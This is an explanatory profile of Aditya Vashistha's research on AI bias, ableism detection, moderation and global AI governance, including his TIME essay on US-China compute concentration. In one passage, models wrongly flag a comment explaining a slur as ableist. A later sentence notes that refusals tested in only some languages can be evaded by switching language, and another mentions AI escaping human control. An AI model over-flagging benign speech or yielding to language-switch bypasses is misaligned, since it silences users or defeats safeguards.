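Two of Vashistha's co-authors on ASHABot, Hamid Abdullah and Mohit Jain, later worked without him on *We Are Tired of Explaining* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2026), a study of how ASHAs talk to patients. In the study, 20 ASHAs spoke by phone to an actor who voiced worries about family planning, then tried a chatbot for practising such conversations.

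### Recognising ableism

Many online platforms use AI to find abusive comments. To learn whether it recognises ableism, prejudice against disabled people, Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024), in *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, collected 175 ableist comments and 25 others. They asked 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled Americans to rate samples of them from 1 to 10 for toxicity and ableism. They then compared these ratings with the scores of four LLMs and three toxicity classifiers, which are programs built to detect abuse. The average scores for the ableist comments were as follows:

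| Rater | Toxicity | Ableism |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.07 | 7.15 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.01 | 6.19 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.50 | 8.23 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6.28 | 7.73 |
| Llama 3.1 | 6.91 | 7.34 |
| Gemini Flash | 5.32 | 5.49 |
| OpenAI's classifier | 4.03 | – |
| Microsoft's classifier (Azure) | 3.39 | – |
| Google's classifier (Perspective) | 3.34 | – |

The classifiers did much worse than the LLMs, which had most trouble with insults phrased as compliments. Disabled people rated "You should consider it a gift, autism makes you smart" 9.67 for toxicity, while GPT-4 rated it 3.80. The models also rated some comments too harshly. Claude gave 6.6 for ableism to a comment explaining that a word for people with dwarfism is a slur, while disabled people gave it 1.33. A moderation system that made this error could silence the people it was meant to protect.

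The researchers gave the human raters, but not the LLMs, definitions of toxicity and ableism, so some of the gap may reflect different understandings of those words.

Another 40 disabled people reviewed the LLMs' explanations of why comments were ableist. Many found them vague, clinical or judgemental, and one called them "condemnation with no explanation". Their written responses don't show whether a warmer explanation would change the mind of someone who had posted an ableist comment. *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), by other researchers, extends the comparison to how AI rewrites such language.

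The group has since studied ableism in text that AI itself writes. For *ABLEIST*, Phutane, Jung and colleagues (2025) had six LLMs write 2,820 conversations in which two managers discuss a job candidate. They varied the candidate's disability, gender, nationality and caste while keeping age and experience the same. Nearly all (99.7%) of the conversations about disabled candidates contained at least one of eight kinds of harm, such as treating the person as a token or an inspiration. Some of these harms were more common when the candidate also belonged to a marginalised gender or caste. Widely used safety tools flagged none of the conversations.

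The 99.7% figure depends on broad definitions of harm. One example was a manager's remark that, "with the right tools", disabled people can be as productive as anyone else. Phutane and colleagues count this as ableist because it presents technology as a way of overcoming disability, but many readers would take it as support. The conversations are fictional, and the prompts drew attention to the candidates' identities. The audit shows assumptions in what the models write but does not measure how often an employer using the models would reject a disabled applicant.

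### Harmful content in group chats

Automated moderation also works poorly in languages with little digital text. In *Think Outside the Data* (2025), Vashistha, his student Farhana Shahid and a co-author examine colonial biases and systemic problems in how moderation systems are built, as well as the shortage of data.

On WhatsApp, encryption prevents the company from reading messages in private groups. In *Conversational Agents to Facilitate Deliberation on Harmful Content in WhatsApp Groups* (2024), Vashistha, Agarwal and Shahid explored an alternative in which an AI agent would detect a potentially harmful message and guide the group through a discussion of it. WhatsApp users who were shown an example generally thought the agent would help people identify and challenge such messages, but they wanted the discussion to be anonymous so that they would not have to confront other members.

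These were reactions to a proposed design, so they can't show whether people would join such discussions or whether harmful messages would become less common. Sangeet Swara gives some reason for caution, because users there also judged one another's posts, and the men who cast most of the votes were fairly tolerant of abuse.

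## What does he say about AI safety, Western bias and who governs AI?

Vashistha treats such gaps in how well AI works for different people as a safety issue. He also argues that leading models reflect Western values, and that most countries have too little influence over a technology their citizens increasingly use.

### What counts as safe AI

He told the Infosys Knowledge Institute that AI safety should also cover quality-of-service harms, though people often equate safe AI with unbiased and fair AI. This broader definition makes safety "also about what AI should do", not only what it should avoid.

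He gave the example of voice assistants such as Alexa and Google Home, which he said worked really well for urban white men in the West but less well for someone with an Indian accent like his own. He thinks this is sometimes still true. When the device mishears Indian users, they repeat themselves or give up, and so get less from the product than other buyers do. A test for slurs and stereotypes would not detect this problem, because its responses contain nothing offensive about Indians.

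Vashistha mentioned tokenisation as one technical cause. Before a language model processes text, a program cuts it into pieces from a fixed list. Developers usually build the list from the most common strings in a sample of text, so a mostly English sample keeps many English words whole. He said the method can work poorly for agglutinative languages, which form long words by adding one ending after another, as Tamil and Turkish do. The program splits such words into many pieces. Companies commonly charge by the piece, so the same message can cost more in Tamil than in English.

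Algorithmic fairness researchers usually count unequal performance as unfairness, so his distinction is partly about labels. But the label matters because developers and regulators are more likely to hold back a system they consider unsafe than one they consider uneven.

Leading AI companies often use "safety" to mean preventing catastrophes. These include misuse, such as a model helping someone build a weapon, and loss of control, where AI systems act against people's wishes and nobody can stop them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that increasingly autonomous AI could escape human control and potentially threaten humanity, as Bauschard (2026) notes in *The Race to What?* The Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* adds that faulty or compromised AI could start or widen a war.

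Defining AI safety as preventing catastrophe focuses effort on harms that nobody could undo and that would hurt Indians as surely as Americans. But a model could pass every safety test for weapons knowledge and still give a health worker worse advice in Hindi than in English. Vashistha's definition includes that harm, which researchers can measure today.

His definition doesn't account for the size of a performance gap or the severity of the harm. Every AI system works better for some people than for others, so on a strict reading none is safe. A smart speaker that mishears a song request would count as unsafe, as would a model that helps a terrorist. Vashistha did not say in the interview how large a gap makes a system unsafe. He did name healthcare and education as high-stakes uses, and he said that AI's potential is no reason to apply it everywhere.

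The two kinds of safety can also conflict. Developers reduce quality-of-service harm by making models more capable in more languages and giving more people access. Fear of catastrophe can lead them to do the opposite. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, gave an example at a June 2026 panel with Vashistha (Chandran, 2026, *The Great AI Divide*). Anthropic at first released its Mythos model only to small groups of companies it had selected. Someone worried about misuse would see that as a sensible precaution, but a hospital in Kenya may see it as exclusion. Pakistan's government raised both concerns at the UN in September, when it backed calls to slow frontier AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping" (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*).

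In other cases the same work serves both aims. If a model reliably refuses dangerous requests only in the languages its developers tested, anyone can get around the refusal by switching languages. Vashistha made the related point at the panel that many safety benchmarks ignore ableism, although a billion people have a disability.

He did not discuss catastrophic misuse or loss of control in the Infosys interview or in Chandran's account of the panel, and nobody asked him about them in either, so his view of those risks can't be judged from these sources. In April 2026 he was due to speak in a session called "Safety and Ethics with AI" at a symposium he had helped to organise, according to the programme for Cornell University's *Artificial Intelligence and the Global South* (2026). Another talk in the session was about technology-facilitated violence against women in Sudan.

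### Whom do the models serve?

Vashistha calls GPT, Gemini, Llama and Claude "Eurocentric and Western-centric". He says they encode the values of about 15% of humanity and neglect the knowledge, beliefs and rituals of the other 85%. At the panel, he described the favoured minority with a term from psychology, WEIRD societies (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic).

He recalled that early versions of ChatGPT always described a headscarf and a white beard when asked what a Muslim man looks like, and described Hindu men as wearing saffron. He accepts that developers have since reduced such biases but considers them still "deeply rooted". One reason he gave is that developers train models on preference data, or records of which answers people prefer, and many of these data sets do not exist for most countries in the Global South.

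As a population figure, 85% is about right. High-income countries have 17% of the world's people, according to World Bank figures in The Express Tribune's *Will AI tear down the wall or build another?*, which leaves 83% elsewhere. The same high-income countries account for 87% of notable AI models. But some of them, such as Japan, South Korea and Saudi Arabia, aren't Western. The 85% figure also doesn't measure how many people have low incomes, another group Vashistha studies, because it includes wealthy families in Delhi and São Paulo and leaves out poor ones in Detroit.

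The 85% also includes China, which has about 17% of the world's population. Without China, the figure falls to about 68%. In the Infosys interview, Chinese people are therefore among those whom AI neglects, while in his later TIME essay China is one of the two powers that leave everyone else behind. Europe moves from the included group to the excluded one, because its values are supposedly built into the models but it has little of the computing power. Both arguments can be right, but the excluded majority is a different set of people in each.

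The larger difficulty is that counting where people live doesn't measure how well AI serves them. By his own account, voice assistants worked best for urban white men, who are well under 15% of humanity. Automated moderation poorly served the disabled Americans in his group's ableism research, even though they live in the West. Autocomplete pulled his Indian participants' writing towards American style, but it still saved them at least as much time as it saved the Americans.

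Other ways of counting give different figures. GZERO Media's *AI can only help people who can access electricity and internet* quotes a 2025 estimate that around half the world has no access to AI, after allowing for barriers such as language. Leading models effectively serve only a small percentage of the world's 7,000 languages, according to the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, but most people speak one of the few hundred largest languages, so the share of people left out is smaller than the share of languages. Vashistha's general point is well supported. ICTworks, a site about technology in development, also reports that most major models do worse outside English. The 85% is best read as the share of people at risk of worse service, and how much worse varies greatly among them.

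### The TIME essay and its figures

On 21 November 2026, TIME published an essay by Vashistha (2026), *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*. According to its standfirst, the rest of the world has little say in how AI is "built, tested, and governed". In the essay, as summarised in Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026), Vashistha argues that AI is entering schools, hospitals and government offices around the world, while people elsewhere decide what the safety standards are, which languages frontier models support and whose values they reflect. He wants the billions of people outside the United States and China to have a say in what AI is for, whose needs it serves and how it is governed.

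The summary lists three sets of figures from the essay:

- The United States received about 72% of the world's new AI computing capacity between 2022 and June 2026, China 10%, and all other countries together 18%.
- The two countries used about 70% of the electricity that data centres consumed in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency.
- Employers in the two countries accounted for three-quarters of the authors at the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, according to a Carnegie Endowment study that covered over 10,000 of them.

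The first set comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI. Its *Geopolitics of AI* lists the source as a database of AI chip imports launched on 27 October 2026, and gives 72% for the United States and "about 10%" for China, including chips China makes itself. The 18% is the remainder.

何 (2026) explains in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report, that Epoch worked mainly from customs records because firms in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips. China has about 18% of the chips but only 10% of the computing power, because it relies more on weaker chips. The American share of new capacity rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, so computing power is becoming more concentrated in the US.

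Epoch has measured the same thing in other ways, and China's share depends on the method:

| What Epoch AI measured | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips, by destination, since 2022 | 72% | About 10% |
| Performance of known AI computing clusters, May 2025 | About 75% | 15% |
| Ownership of AI computing power, end of 2025 | 71% (five companies alone) | Just over 5% |

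The ownership figures come from another Epoch listing and from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. The five companies are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Smuggling makes the Chinese share harder to measure. In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's computing power, with a wide margin of error.

Vashistha's main point still holds, and ownership strengthens it, since American companies also own data centres abroad. The word "bipolar" fits the figures less well, because the United States is the only dominant country when new capacity is measured per person. Its share of new capacity is about 17 times its share of world population, compared with about 0.6 times for China and 0.2 times for everyone else.

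His other two statistics are less precise. Data centres also run email, video and banking, so their electricity use is an imperfect measure of AI. The NeurIPS count classifies researchers by employer, so an Indian researcher at Google in California adds to the American total. People from the Global South do help build frontier AI, but many work for American organisations. Vashistha, as a professor at Cornell, is in much the same position.

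### Do other countries really have so little say?

Computing power is also only a proxy for influence. A clinic in Nairobi can use a model that runs in Virginia, and a government with no chips can still regulate how its hospitals use AI. Other countries have more suppliers than the essay's title implies. Dhanani (2026), in *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary*, argues that countries in the Global South are gaining choices as China, India and the Gulf states expand what they offer.

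Much of that choice comes from open-weight models. Anyone can download, run and modify them, so a country can adapt them without permission from Washington or Beijing. Many come from Chinese developers, whose technology was spreading across the developing world, The Diplomat reported in 2025. IT-Online, a South African outlet, says such models are highly attractive for African economies and puts the cost of running them at as little as $1.71 per million tokens, the pieces of text that models process. Developers in the Global South already adapt open models from Meta, Google, Alibaba and Mistral to local languages, according to ICTworks.

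This is the strongest objection to the essay's claim, because it concerns control as well as access. Vashistha has a good reply in his own group's audit, which found that models adapted for India were no closer to Indian opinion than global ones. Later adaptation may not undo the choices made by the original developer, who can also stop releasing new versions. But the audit concerns values, and a farmer who wants a correct answer about crop disease may care little about a model's values. Winter-Levy said at the panel that open models slightly behind the frontier might be good enough for most purposes, which would make the outlook "much less bleak". They would be a poor substitute in national security and parts of finance and science, where a rival may have a better model.

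India and the United Arab Emirates want models of their own, but Winter-Levy pointed out that they would still depend on chips from Nvidia and data centres that American companies service. Joshi (2026) draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same two countries in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, arguing that complete independence is unrealistic for most nations but dependence on the United States or China is not inevitable.

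Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) objects to the idea of a race. Private investment drives American AI towards larger models and software agents, while state planning steers China towards robots and other physical uses, cheaper computing and a self-reliant chip industry. The objection is fair, but it matters little for Vashistha's complaint, because other countries would have just as little say in the decisions if the US and China had different goals.

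"Little say" was truer of AI governance in the narrow sense a few years ago. The UN now has a forum on AI open to all its members, which the Center on International Cooperation discusses in *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). At the General Assembly in September, Turkey's president called for a UN convention on AI, and South Korea's president proposed a global AI hub so that no country misses the basic benefits. But the UN's trade and development agency has warned that 118 countries have no representation in major discussions of AI governance, according to The Express Tribune. UN membership also gives a government no power over what a company in San Francisco trains or releases.

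### What does he propose?

Newsroom America's summary reports the demand for a say but no specific way to meet it. Vashistha's proposals elsewhere mostly concern how developers build and test AI. He wants them to collect data from more cultures, represent more languages, involve excluded groups in design and choose carefully what AI is used for. These steps would address quality-of-service harm, but companies could take all of them without giving up any control.

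At the panel, he said it was too soon to tell whether India's AI summit in February 2026 had offered a third way between the two powers. He counted it as a success that heads of state, technology executives and civil society groups had met to discuss the Global South and form partnerships.

Others have suggested how countries could turn discussion into influence. The Global's *The Politics of Inevitability* (2026) recommends regional collaboration for states that lack capacity. Winter-Levy argues that a country should work out what the United States or China needs from it, such as minerals, energy, data or chip-making equipment, and trade that for lasting guarantees of access to the best models. Vashistha could adopt either idea without changing his argument.

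Bargaining would work best for countries such as the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea, which have key roles in the chip supply chain. Many of the poorest countries have much less to offer. A government that wins a better deal also won't necessarily use it to help the people Vashistha's research focuses on. India, for example, could gain great influence over AI without giving any to its disabled citizens, rural women and lower castes.
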